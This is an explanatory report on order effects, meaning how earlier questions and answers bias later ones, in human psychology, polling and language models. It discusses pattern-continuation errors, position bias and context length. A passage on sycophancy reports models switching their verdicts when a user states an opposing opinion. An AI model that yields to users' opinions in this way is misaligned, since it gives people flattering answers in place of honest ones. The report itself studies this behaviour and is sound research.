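# How earlier questions in a session cause errors on later ones, in people and in language models

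## What it means for one question to affect the next

An order effect is a change in the answer to a question caused by earlier questions or answers. Psychologists and pollsters have studied these effects in people for decades. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, show them too, even when the earlier questions are unrelated to the later one. This matters in practice because companies now have models review code, moderate comments and mark exams, often with many items in one conversation because that costs less (Temkit 2026, *AMEL*).

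A short quiz gives the idea. Answer each question with the first word that comes to mind.

- What goes up the chimney when wood burns?
- What are you when you have no money left?
- What do you tell to make your friends laugh?
- Which tree grows from an acorn?
- What do you call the white of an egg?

People usually answer smoke, broke, joke and oak, and then very often call the white of an egg the "yolk". The correct answer is "the white" or "albumen", since the yolk is the yellow part. Lumen Learning's *States of Consciousness*, a unit of an online psychology course, has a similar series and attributes the error to people expecting a fifth rhyme after the first four answers.

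That is plausible, but the slip alone does not prove it. People associate "yolk" with eggs, so some would give that answer even if they heard the egg question on its own. To measure the effect of the rhymes, a researcher has to ask other people the egg question without the rhymes and count how many still say "yolk".

Most of the terms for this subject come from that comparison. The egg question is the *target question*, the one whose answer the experimenter counts. The four questions before it, with their answers, are its *history*, and because those answers rhyme, they also form a *run*. Asking the egg question with no history is the *isolated condition*.

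### What a chat model has in front of it

A person remembers the earlier questions and answers, but a chat model keeps no private memory of the conversation. It writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the text in the model's input and on its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which don't change during the conversation. So when a user sends a fifth message, the software sends the model the first four again, along with its four replies.

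A *turn* here is one message and the reply to it, and a *session* is one continuous conversation in which the model can read everything said so far. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on Claude models, calls the interface stateless and tells them to send the full conversation every time. OpenAI's documentation describes its own requests the same way. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, but the earlier text remains part of the input, and OpenAI bills for all of it again on every turn.

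A language model's input includes its own earlier answers along with the user's questions, and the model uses both as evidence about what should come next. The input usually doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different answer each time, though OpenAI lets some models reread the reasoning they wrote on earlier turns.

An experimenter can also write the model's earlier answers for it. Anthropic lets developers do this, which is very convenient for experiments. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote either "yes" or "no" as the model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then measured the model's answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The two conversations differed in exactly one token, so any difference in the second answer came from that token.

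*The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested the effect of removing a model's earlier answers. It recorded dialogues with six models that answer questions about videos, then deleted the models' earlier replies, kept the user's messages and asked for the final answer again. Accuracy rose in all six models, by 2.4 points in one and 12.1 in another. Wrong earlier replies also biased the answers that followed.

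### Why continuing a pattern is usually right

Models shouldn't ignore their history, because it can show them what task to do. If a model is given three English words, each with its French translation, and then a fourth English word, it will supply the French without being told to translate. This is called *in-context learning*. The model picks up a task or a regularity from examples in its input, without any change to its weights (*Stories in Space*, 2026).

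A common way to describe this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the account in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), each example shifts the model's "belief" about which task or persona is in play. "Belief" here is shorthand for a set of probabilities:

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{task}) \times P(\text{task})$$

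The evidence can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one quiz in a thousand is a rhyming quiz, where every answer rhymes with the first, and that in an ordinary quiz each later answer has a one in fifty chance of rhyming with the first. Three more rhymes after "smoke" are then 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 times as likely in a rhyming quiz as in an ordinary one. They change the odds from about 1,000 to 1 against a rhyming quiz to about 125 to 1 in favour.

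Someone who expects a fifth rhyme after four is reasoning quite well, and is usually right. After four French translations, the user almost certainly wants a fifth, and a user who has accepted four one-word answers probably doesn't want an essay next. A model that ignored earlier items would be worse at much of what people use it for.

The pattern becomes a problem when the target question's correct answer doesn't fit it. Knowing that the quiz answers rhyme is no reason to think that the white of an egg is a yolk. The solver has to give the content of the question more weight than the pattern. How well language models do this has to be tested by experiment, because it can't be derived from Bayes' rule.

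### Putting a number on it

The definition of an order effect is a subtraction:

$$\text{order effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{target question, history}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{target question alone})$$

The first term is the probability of a particular answer with the history present. The second is the probability of the same answer in the isolated condition, which for a model means a new session. Each possible answer has its own order effect, so the answer has to be specified.

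In a small example, again with invented numbers, a model answers a series of four-option questions whose right answer is always B, and then a target question whose right answer is not B. Over many such target questions, the model is right 90% of the time when it gets the question alone and 78% of the time when it gets it after the series.

| Answer to the target question | Alone | After the run | Order effect |
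|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90% | 78% | −12 points |
| B, the run's answer, wrong here | 4% | 15% | +11 points |
| Any other wrong answer | 6% | 7% | +1 point |

Accuracy has fallen by 12 points, so the error rate has more than doubled, from 10% to 22%. The most important change is in the middle row, where wrong answers of B rise from 4 per hundred questions in the isolated condition to 15 after the run. A *pattern-continuation error* is a wrong answer that extends a regularity in the history and that the model would not have given in the isolated condition. At most 4 of those 15 wrong answers would have occurred anyway, so at least 11 are pattern-continuation errors.

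The fall in accuracy alone could not have shown that the model was repeating itself. Accuracy could have fallen by the same 12 points if the history had made the model choose the other wrong answers more often, with B steady at 4%.

We also can't say for certain which errors are the 11. A model usually draws its words at random from its probabilities, so it may answer the same question differently on two tries. To account for this, Temkit put every item to the models ten times in each condition and compared the shares of wrong answers.

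The history exerts a *pull* when the order effect on the run's answer is positive, as it is here, and a *push* when the effect is negative, meaning the model avoids the answer it has been giving. Psychologists call a pull assimilation and a push contrast. Temkit's bias score is the same subtraction, applied to whichever verdict dominated the history.

A pull toward B can also raise accuracy, if B is the right answer to the target question. A test with many such questions would make the model look better than it is.

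Some experiments have no isolated condition and compare two histories instead. Armstrong's measures how much the second answer differs depending on whether the first was "yes" or "no". *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) includes a looser comparison, of questions that came up more than once across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. Some of these questions got inconsistent answers in different conversations, more often when the conversations stuck to one topic. Comparisons like these can show that the history matters, but not which history moved the model away from the answer it would have given to the question alone.

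### Effects that look similar

Earlier questions and answers also make the input longer, which may hurt performance whatever the added text contains. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant material between the facts of a problem and the question about them. Across five models, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even though the models could still recite the facts. Performance fell even when the filler was blank space, and when they masked it so that the model could not attend to it.

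In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) disputes part of this. The task was to find a four-digit code stated once in a long text. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a small model still found the code at least 96% of the time. When Liu filled the same space with statements of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the same item, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Masking the neutral filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible had no effect, so the masking itself seems to do damage. Liu tested retrieval only on small models and allows that length may still hurt reasoning, since blank padding lowered one model's score on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, from 59.1% to 36.0%.

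The turns of a run resemble one another and the target question, so they are probably closer to Liu's rival statements than to the neutral filler. Two other results also suggest that length is not the main cause. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave models up to 2,000 items in one prompt and found that the number of items was more closely related to failure than the amount of text was. In Temkit's experiments, 50 turns of one-sided history shifted the verdicts no more than 5 turns did. Still, a clean test would compare the run with a history of equal length that does not contain it.

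Models tend to give in when a user states an opinion or disputes an answer, which researchers call sycophancy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) isolated this effect in eleven leading models by replaying a conversation with the user's line and again with only that line deleted. On short moral stories, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini switch its verdict more often, by 38.1 percentage points, but did not change how often Claude Opus 5 switched.

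In the order effects this report covers, the earlier questions and the model's own answers to them influence its later answers, without anyone stating an opinion. Huang and Zhang's control also shows some of this influence. Without the user's line, the models changed their verdicts on the moral stories far less often than they would have if each new answer had been independent of the earlier one, so the earlier answer made them more likely to repeat their verdict.

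**Preference for an option's position.** A model may favour option A or option D even when it has seen no earlier questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through positions A to D across the whole of MMLU. When the models answered directly, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Models that reasoned at length before answering were almost unaffected by the answer's position.

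However, the two problems can combine. With five worked examples before the question, the gap grew to 56.9 points for Qwen3-1.7B but shrank to 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues note that the right answers in such examples may be unevenly spread over the options.

**Earlier turns can contain information that later answers need.** If a user mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a recipe, the answer should change. Under the subtraction above, this change is an order effect, but a desirable one. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations and judged that only 36.4% of users' later messages could stand on their own. The quality of the replies fell substantially when the researchers deleted the whole history.

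The same reply can contain both useful and harmful carry-over. In one of the researchers' examples, the user had asked for code that uses UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming a rival method. The model needed the history to understand that request, but it also copied a distance setting from the UMAP code into the new code, where it was a bug. When the researchers removed the model's previous reply and kept the user's messages, the model wrote correct code.

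## People: water jars, rhyming questions and series of judgments

People also apply a repeated solution to a new problem when a more appropriate response is available (Binz and Schulz, 2021). Psychologists call this mental set, or *Einstellung*, a German word for a setting or an attitude. Abraham Luchins described the effect in his doctoral thesis, published in 1942, and psychologists still use its puzzles.

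### Water jars

In each puzzle, the solver must measure out a given amount of water using three jars of known sizes, A, B and C, and an unlimited supply of water. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the amount is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units in B. The rule is B − A − 2C.

After a warm-up, Luchins gave people five puzzles in a row that this rule solves. He then gave them puzzles with a much shorter solution. The rule also solves most of these, but it gives the wrong amount on puzzle 9.

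| Puzzle | Jars A, B, C | Amount wanted | B − A − 2C gives | Short solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first of the five) | 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 7 | 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 8 | 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9 | 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 | 18, 48, 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11 | 14, 36, 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

According to the figures textbooks usually give, 83% of the people who had done the five practice puzzles kept using the long rule on puzzles 7 and 8, and 64% failed puzzle 9, which requires only subtracting 3 from 28. In a control group that did the later puzzles without the practice, almost nobody used the long rule, and only 5% failed puzzle 9.

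The 83% figure is better known, but those people still got the right amount of water, with some unnecessary pouring. On puzzle 9, the habit keeps people from finding the answer, and the order effect on the failure rate is 64 − 5 = 59 percentage points. This difference isn't an exact count of pattern-continuation errors, since it would also include anyone who tries the long rule, gets 42 and gives up. That person fails because of the earlier puzzles but doesn't give a wrong answer that continues their pattern.

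When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). Without a warning, about 17% gave up the long rule. A large minority still kept to the long rule despite the warning. However, a later paper on the puzzles, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools, concluded that the various attempts to prevent the set, or to weaken it once it had formed, were on the whole quite ineffective.

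Crooks and McNeil, in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave people 0, 1, 5, 10 or 20 practice puzzles and found that more practice led to worse performance. Luchins had thought that a longer run made no difference, but he had only anecdotal evidence. The group with no practice is the isolated condition, so the design can separate the effect of one earlier puzzle from the effect of many. Temkit's models, by contrast, were no more biased after a long run than after a short one.

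Thinking aloud doesn't seem to help people catch the mistake. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions?*, Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić (2020) asked some solvers to think aloud as they worked on the jars, and the effect was as large for them as for the others. This suited the researchers, who wanted to use the spoken thoughts as evidence of how solvers think.

Expertise does not reliably protect people either. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position that could be won by a well-known mate in five moves or a less familiar mate in three, and asked for the shortest win. Players who saw the familiar mate said they were looking for a quicker one, but recordings of their eye movements showed that their gaze kept returning to the squares that mattered for the mate they already had. When the researchers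 changed the position so that the familiar mate no longer worked, players found the short one.

The chess players' habit came from years of play, not from earlier questions in the experiment, so strictly speaking this is not an order effect. But it suggests why a warning helps only some people. If a person's first idea determines where they look, trying harder will mostly make them search the same place more closely.

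Luchins did not think habits were bad. Knowing the rule helps a person solve a sixth puzzle of the same kind. He thought the danger began when "the habit masters the individual", a phrase of his that Futility Closet quotes.

### Rhyming questions and priming

The egg quiz is less well documented than the jars. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) describes a version in which five questions with rhyming answers (oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke) come before a question about the white of an egg. He writes that the "vast majority" of people then wrongly answer "yolk", but he gives no percentage and doesn't compare them with people who heard only two rhymes or none.

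His own explanation makes the missing control group more of a problem. He lists three causes, and only the rhymes depend on the earlier questions. The other two come from the egg question itself. It contains its own answer, "the white", which is very unusual for a question, and the other correct answer, "albumen", is a rarely used word that comes to mind less readily than "yolk".

There is better evidence that the sound of one word can bring another to mind. In *Phonological Priming Effects on Word Retrieval and Tip-of-the-Tongue Experiences*, James and Burke (2000) had young and older adults read words aloud before answering general-knowledge questions. Some of the words shared sounds with the answer, as "abstract" shares its first syllable with "abdicate". After reading such words, people gave more correct answers and less often felt that the answer was on the tip of their tongue. In the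 egg quiz, the earlier words share sounds with the wrong answer instead, so the same mechanism presumably makes people more likely to say it.

If so, the yolk slip differs from the water jars, where Luchins's solvers had learned a rule and kept applying it. A person could say "yolk" without noticing that the answers rhyme. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having people read oak, croak and joke from a list, with no quiz, and then asking about the egg. If they slipped as often as people who had taken the quiz, sound alone would be enough to cause the slip.

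Psychologists call this kind of influence priming. *Investigating the effects of multiple primes* (Brodeur, 1994) describes the standard experiment on how context affects reading. A person sees one word and then a second item, which may be a word or a meaningless string of letters. People respond faster when the second item is a word related to the first, such as "nurse" after "doctor". David Meyer and Roger Schvaneveldt reported this in 1971, and many experiments have since replicated it.

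Priming can change what people answer as well as how fast they respond. In a word-association task, people say the first word that a cue brings to mind, and researchers use the answers to estimate how strongly words are connected. Playfoot and Burysek (2024) recommend a new random order of cues for each participant, because the order can otherwise distort those estimates. The evidence for priming is more mixed when words name things that look alike than when they are related in meaning. *Semantic priming*, a thesis chapter, describes early studies that found an effect of appearance and a better-designed follow-up that found it only after a task that had drawn attention to what things look like. It also describes two studies that found no effect, though a considerable number of others found some.

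*Social priming* is a separate claim, that a few words can change how someone behaves afterwards. John Bargh and colleagues reported in 1996 that students walked down the corridor more slowly after unscrambling sentences containing words to do with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no slowing. In a second experiment, they found it only when they had led the people running the sessions to expect slow walkers. Several other well-known social priming results have also failed to replicate. These failures give little reason to doubt word priming, which researchers measure many times per person, on the very next word, whereas the walking study took one measurement per person, of something far removed from the words.

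### Judgments pulled toward the last one

Luchins and the inventors of the egg quiz chose the order of their items deliberately. Earlier items also affect later ones when the order is random and there is nothing to learn from it.

In 2014 Jason Fischer and David Whitney described such an effect in vision and called it *serial dependence*. In the usual experiment, an observer briefly sees a striped patch at some tilt, then turns a bar to match it, and repeats this many times. People's settings are pulled toward the previous tilt, even though it has no bearing on the current one.

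Serial dependence has a name unfortunately close to that of the serial-position effect, which concerns which items in a list people remember. Bennet Murdock (1962) read people lists of 10 to 40 words and asked them to recall as many as they could in any order. They recalled the last few words best, the first few well and the middle ones poorly. In serial dependence, an earlier item changes the observer's response to a new one.

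In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) analysed a public dataset of 20 observers and found a small pull toward the previous tilt, 1.75 degrees at its strongest. Tilts two and three places back had no detectable effect.

In their own 83 observers, the tilt two places back at first seemed to exert a stronger pull (3.81 degrees) than the most recent one (2.73 degrees). Much of this was an artifact, because a person's successive settings tend to resemble one another, and this alone can make an older tilt look influential. When the researchers removed the influence of the previous response, the pull from two places back dropped to 2.12 degrees and the most recent tilt again had the strongest effect. The same problem can occur in any series of questions. Each earlier answer partly reflects its question, so an experimenter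 who only observes the series will struggle to tell whether the earlier question or the earlier answer influenced the next answer.

To explore why vision would work like this, Higashi and colleagues trained small neural networks to remove noise from ordinary video. The networks had a memory of earlier frames, and they used it even though nothing in their training rewarded them for doing so. Memory reduced the error in the cleaned-up picture at every level of noise, and it helped more as the noise increased. The researchers then showed the networks random sequences of tilted stripes. A network trained without noise had practically no bias (0.03 degrees). In networks trained with noise, the pull rose from 0.51 degrees with the lightest noise to 2.90 with the heaviest.

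Each frame of ordinary video is much like the one before, so using the previous frame to fill in details hidden by noise works well. With a random sequence of stripes, the same method produces errors, much as in-context learning can when a question breaks the pattern.

At a medium noise level, a hundred such networks had an average pull of 1.81 degrees, very close to the 1.75 degrees of the human observers in the public dataset. This match is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because networks with less or more noise would have missed the human figure. The fact that the pull grew with noise is better evidence.

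### Decisions pushed away from the last one

People who make yes-or-no decisions for a living tend to err in the other direction. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American asylum judges, Indian loan officers and baseball umpires, and in all three groups a yes made the next yes less likely. Their basic model is

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_t$$

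where $Y_t$ is 1 if the current decision is a yes and 0 if it is a no, and $Y_{t-1}$ is the decision before. The controls stand for whatever else might affect the decision, such as the merits of the case, and $\varepsilon_t$ is what remains unexplained. $\beta_1$ is then the change in the probability of a yes when the previous decision was a yes instead of a no. If the cases come in random order and only their merits count, it should be zero. A negative value is a push. There is no isolated condition here, only a comparison of two histories.

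The asylum data cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges between 1985 and 2013. Judges heard roughly two cases a day and granted asylum in 29% of them. The controls include the applicant's nationality, whether the applicant had a lawyer, and recent decisions by the judge and by others in the same court.

The loan officers' decisions came from an earlier experiment by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, who had bank staff in India review old loan applications, six to a session, in random order. The banks' records showed which loans had turned out well. The experimenters also varied the pay. Under the flat scheme, an officer earned 20 rupees for each loan approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. The other two schemes rewarded accuracy.

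**Umpires.** When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire has to call the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. Cameras record where each pitch went. The study used about 1.5 million such calls by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012 and controlled for pitch location.

| Decisions | Histories compared | Change in the chance of a yes (for umpires, a strike) |
|---|---|---|
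| Asylum, all cases | grant or denial | −0.5 points |
| Asylum, narrowed sample | grant or denial | −3.3 points |
| Asylum, narrowed sample | two grants or two denials | −5.5 points |
| Loans, flat pay | approval or rejection | −8 points |
| Loans, flat pay, moderate officers | approval or rejection | −23 points |
| Umpires, all calls | strike or ball | −0.9 points |
| Umpires, uninterrupted calls | two strikes or two balls | −2.1 points |

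The asylum figure that people tend to remember, 3.3 points, comes from a restricted sample. It leaves out judges who grant or deny nearly everything to a given group of applicants, and it includes only pairs of cases that a judge heard on the same day and that reached the court by the same route. There are good reasons for these restrictions. For example, a judge who denies almost everyone has little room to alternate. But across all cases the effect was half a point, and that estimate was only weakly significant in the slides of a 2015 talk by Chen and colleagues.

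How many people got a different decision because of the case before theirs? Let $a$ be the usual share of yeses. Suppose the push lowers the chance of a yes after a yes by $|\beta_1|(1-a)$ and raises it after a no by $|\beta_1|a$. The gap between the two is then $|\beta_1|$, as measured, and the overall share of yeses stays at $a$. A share $a$ of cases follow a yes and the rest follow a no, so

$$\text{share of decisions changed} = a\,|\beta_1|(1-a) + (1-a)\,|\beta_1|\,a = 2|\beta_1|\,a(1-a)$$

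With $a$ at 40%, a push of 3.3 points changes 2 × 0.033 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 1.6%, of decisions. Chen and colleagues report the same figure for the narrowed sample of judges, and 9% for moderate loan officers on flat pay. Some of the changed decisions are grants that would have been denials, so the errors can't be detected from the judges' overall grant rate.

#### Was the order really random?

All of this depends on the order of the cases, because if strong and weak cases happened to alternate, a perfectly fair judge's decisions would alternate too.

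The argument for the asylum courts rests on how cases are assigned and ordered. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they arrive, with exceptions such as when an applicant withdraws or files on an additional issue. Chen and colleagues found no sign of alternation in the case features they could observe. They also point out that a surge of refugees from a war would put similar cases next to each other, which would hide a tendency to alternate decisions rather than create one. That is reasonable, but nobody can check features missing from the records, and the data don't show which decisions were correct.

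The loan experiment has a flaw that looks worse. The order was random, but most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones. The chance that the next loan was good was therefore 60% after a good loan (three of the other five) and 80% after a bad one (four of the other five), so an officer who noticed this would have been right to alternate.

It probably isn't the explanation, though. The experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool. Officers who had realised this was untrue should have used the knowledge most when accuracy paid best, but the push was largest under flat pay. The officers also couldn't have alternated much just by recognising good and bad loans, because they were poor at it. They approved 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones, and a rough calculation from those rates gives a push of about 0.6 points, far short of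 8.

The evidence from umpires best answers the objection, even though earlier calls had only a small effect on later ones. Pitchers certainly don't throw at random, but cameras measure where each pitch goes, so researchers can compare pitches in the same place that followed different calls. Pitchers were also slightly more likely to throw a true strike after a called strike, which makes an effect harder to find.

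#### Why the push happens

Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a streak is due to end, as the explanation. People expect chance to alternate more than it does. Chen and colleagues' 2015 slides illustrate this with two series of 21 coin flips. The series representing how people imagine chance, THTHTTHTHHTTHTTHHTHTT, never has the same side more than twice in a row. The real series, THTHTHHHHHTHHTTTTTHHT, has five heads in a row and later five tails. Similarly, a judge who has just granted two applications may expect the third to be weak before reading it.

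The order of judges' recent decisions matters as well as the number of grants, which an informal quota would not explain. In the narrowed sample, judges who had denied and then granted were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant than judges who had denied twice. Those who had granted and then denied showed no clear difference from the double deniers. The loan officers' estimates for the two mixed orders pointed the other way, though the sample was small and the difference was not significant. Among umpires, the push toward the opposite call was at least as strong after calls that were obvious and correct, so making up for a harsh call doesn't seem to explain it.

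Contrast is harder to dismiss. A middling application may look worse after an excellent one. In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, speed daters were more likely to reject a person who came after someone very attractive. Contrast should grow with the quality of the previous case, but among the judges and loan officers, the measured quality of that case did not help predict the next decision once the previous decision was known. The measures of quality were rough, however, and Chen and colleagues say in their abstract that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

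Whatever the cause, the previous decision had less effect when people had more information or experience, or more reason to be accurate. The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the strike zone as for obvious ones. It was smaller among experienced judges than newer ones, and among loan officers who spent longer on the file. Paying loan officers for accuracy reduced it to nearly zero overall, and to 5 points among the moderate ones.

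The pull in vision also depends on weak evidence, since noisier training made the networks rely more on the previous tilt. In both cases the past seems to fill in for what the present item leaves unclear. The direction may then depend on what people expect of the sequence. They may be pulled toward the previous item when they expect things to stay the same, as visible objects usually do from one moment to the next, and pushed away from it when they expect a change, as they do after a streak of strikes. This might also explain why pollsters find both pulls and pushes between survey questions, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The laboratory observers could set a bar to any angle and had nothing at stake, while the judges had to say yes or no to someone who might face prison or death if sent home.

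## Two questions asked in either order: polls and language models

Pollsters can measure an order effect by splitting a sample at random and asking the two halves the same two questions in opposite orders. Gallup did this on 6 and 7 September 1997 with 1,002 Americans. It asked half of them whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, then asked the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. It asked the other half about Gore first.

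| Rated honest and trustworthy | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |
| Gap | 18 points | 3 points |

A question can't be affected by one that comes after it, so the "asked first" column is the isolated condition for this pair. Clinton gained 7 points when he came after Gore, and Gore lost 8 when he came after Clinton, so each man's figure was pulled toward the other's. *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reports that David Moore, who reviewed the poll in 2002, thought this happened because people saw the two men as very similar.

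Moore's review also covered three Gallup polls with different results. When Gallup asked whether the Republicans Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole were honest, the gap between their ratings was wider when each man was asked about second than when each was asked about first. When it asked how many white people dislike black people and how many black people dislike white people, each figure was higher if its question came second. When it asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame, support for each was lower if he was asked about second. Question order alone is therefore not enough to predict which way an answer will move.

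### How often the two answers differ

Wang and Busemeyer found a regularity in how often people say yes to one question and no to the other. In the Clinton and Gore poll, the probability of this was nearly the same in either order, at 0.221 with Clinton first and 0.225 with Gore first. The order did change how many people said yes to both questions and how many said no to both. With Clinton first, 49% said yes to both and 29% said no to both. With Gore first, the figures were 56% and 21%.

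Wang and Busemeyer call this the QQ equality, for "quantum question":

$$P_{AB}(\text{the answers differ}) = P_{BA}(\text{the answers differ})$$

Here $AB$ means that question A came first, and $BA$ means that question B came first. The equality allows large order effects on each question, as long as they balance so that the total amount of disagreement is the same in both orders. Arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee this, because the two sides of the equality come from different groups of people.

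The next table gives Wang and Busemeyer's figures for all four polls. The figures include only people who gave one of the two answers, so the ratings for Clinton and Gore are a little higher than Gallup's. For the questions about racial hostility, "yes" means "many" or "almost all".

| Questions A and B | Yes to A, asked first → second | Yes to B, asked first → second | Answers differ, A first | Answers differ, B first |
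|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, Gore | 53% → 59% | 76% → 67% | 22.1% | 22.5% |
| Gingrich, Dole | 48% → 41% | 69% → 71% | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| Hostility of whites, of blacks | 42% → 54% | 46% → 56% | 17.9% | 19.8% |
| Rose, Jackson | 66% → 54% | 48% → 36% | 34.2% | 19.1% |

The match in the first row is partly luck. Even if the equality held exactly, sampling error with about 440 people in each half would typically make the two disagreement rates differ by almost 3 points, and they differ by only 0.3. With that much sampling error, one poll can't establish much about whether the equality holds.

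The baseball poll clearly breaks the equality. Wang and Busemeyer say their theory predicts this, because the interviewer read out background before each question (Rose had gambled on games, Jackson had taken gamblers' money), and that background could affect the second answer as well as the first answer could. The explanation is reasonable, but the poll was more than a decade old by then, and explaining a known exception is easier than predicting it in advance.

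A year later, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) reported a larger test in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 72 datasets. According to Inside Science, these were the four Gallup polls, 66 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2001 and 2011, and two laboratory experiments. Each national survey had between 651 and 3,006 participants. The equality held wherever the two questions were asked one right after the other.

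If the equality holds, any change in "yes to A, no to B" answers between the two orders should come with an equal and opposite change in "no to A, yes to B" answers. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report in *What Is Quantum Cognition, and How Is It Applied to Psychology?* that the correlation between the two changes was −0.82 across the 70 national surveys. Sampling error would keep the correlation from reaching −1 even if the equality were exact.

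### The quantum reading

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from a theory before they tested it. The theory uses the mathematics of quantum physics, which physicists developed partly because the order of two measurements can change the results. It does not assume that the brain is a quantum computer.

In the simplest version, a person's beliefs are represented by an arrow of length one in a plane. Each question has two axes at right angles, one for yes and one for no, and the axes for the Gore question are those for the Clinton question rotated by an angle θ. The probability of an answer is the square of the length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis. Giving the answer moves the arrow onto that axis, and its new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

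The equality follows because the two answers differ with probability sin²θ in both orders, whatever the person believed to begin with. After someone says yes to Clinton, their arrow lies on the Clinton-yes axis, at an angle θ from the Gore-yes axis, so they say no to Gore with probability sin²θ. Someone who has said no to Clinton says yes to Gore with the same probability. Starting with Gore also gives sin²θ, because the angle between the axes is the same. In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, θ is 45 degrees, and the yes-rates are 70% for Clinton and 96% for Gore when each is asked about first. Both rates become 50% when asked second, and the answers differ half the time in either order.

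The flat sheet is too simple for real polls. It requires the chance of a yes to Gore after a yes to Clinton to equal the chance of a yes to Clinton after a yes to Gore, but in the Gallup poll these chances are 92% and 74%. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) turns constraints like this one into a general test, and gives an example of data that satisfy the QQ equality but fail the stricter test. Giving each answer several dimensions instead of a single axis removes this constraint, and Wang and Busemeyer prove that the QQ equality still holds in that case.

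The predicted equality impressed people because it has no adjustable parameters, whereas most psychological models have a few that researchers tune until the model fits. Ordinary probability theory has no order effects unless someone adds them, because "A and B" is the same event as "B and A". A modeller can add them by treating question order as extra information, but the theory then doesn't predict how the results in one order relate to the results in the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that quantum probability gives a simple account of the regularity. A more recent paper, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, still describes the equality as a signature of quantum-like structure.

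### Repetition does it too

A signature should belong to one writer, and this one doesn't. Suppose that some people simply repeat their first answer. With probability $r$, a person gives the same answer to the second question as to the first, and otherwise answers the second question as if it had come alone. If the yes-rates for the two questions on their own are $u$ and $v$, then with the first question asked first,

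$$P(\text{yes to the second}) = ru + (1-r)v$$

$$P(\text{the answers differ}) = (1-r)\,[\,u(1-v) + (1-u)v\,]$$

The second formula doesn't change when $u$ and $v$ swap places, so disagreement is the same in both orders. Kang (2026) proves this in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*.

Suppose the repetition rate is 0.2 and the yes-rates are 0.5 for question A and 0.7 for question B. When B comes second, its yes-rate falls from 0.70 to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.66. When A comes second, its rate rises from 0.50 to 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.54. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, a smaller version of the Clinton and Gore pattern. The two answers differ with probability 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 when A comes first, and 0.8 × (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 when B comes first. The QQ equality therefore holds exactly in a model that uses no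 quantum mathematics.

For the equality to hold, people must be as likely to repeat a yes as a no. If they repeat a yes 30% of the time and a no only 10% of the time, the answers differ with probability 0.42 when A comes first and 0.38 when B does, so the equality fails. The test can therefore detect a certain kind of imbalance in how one answer affects the next.

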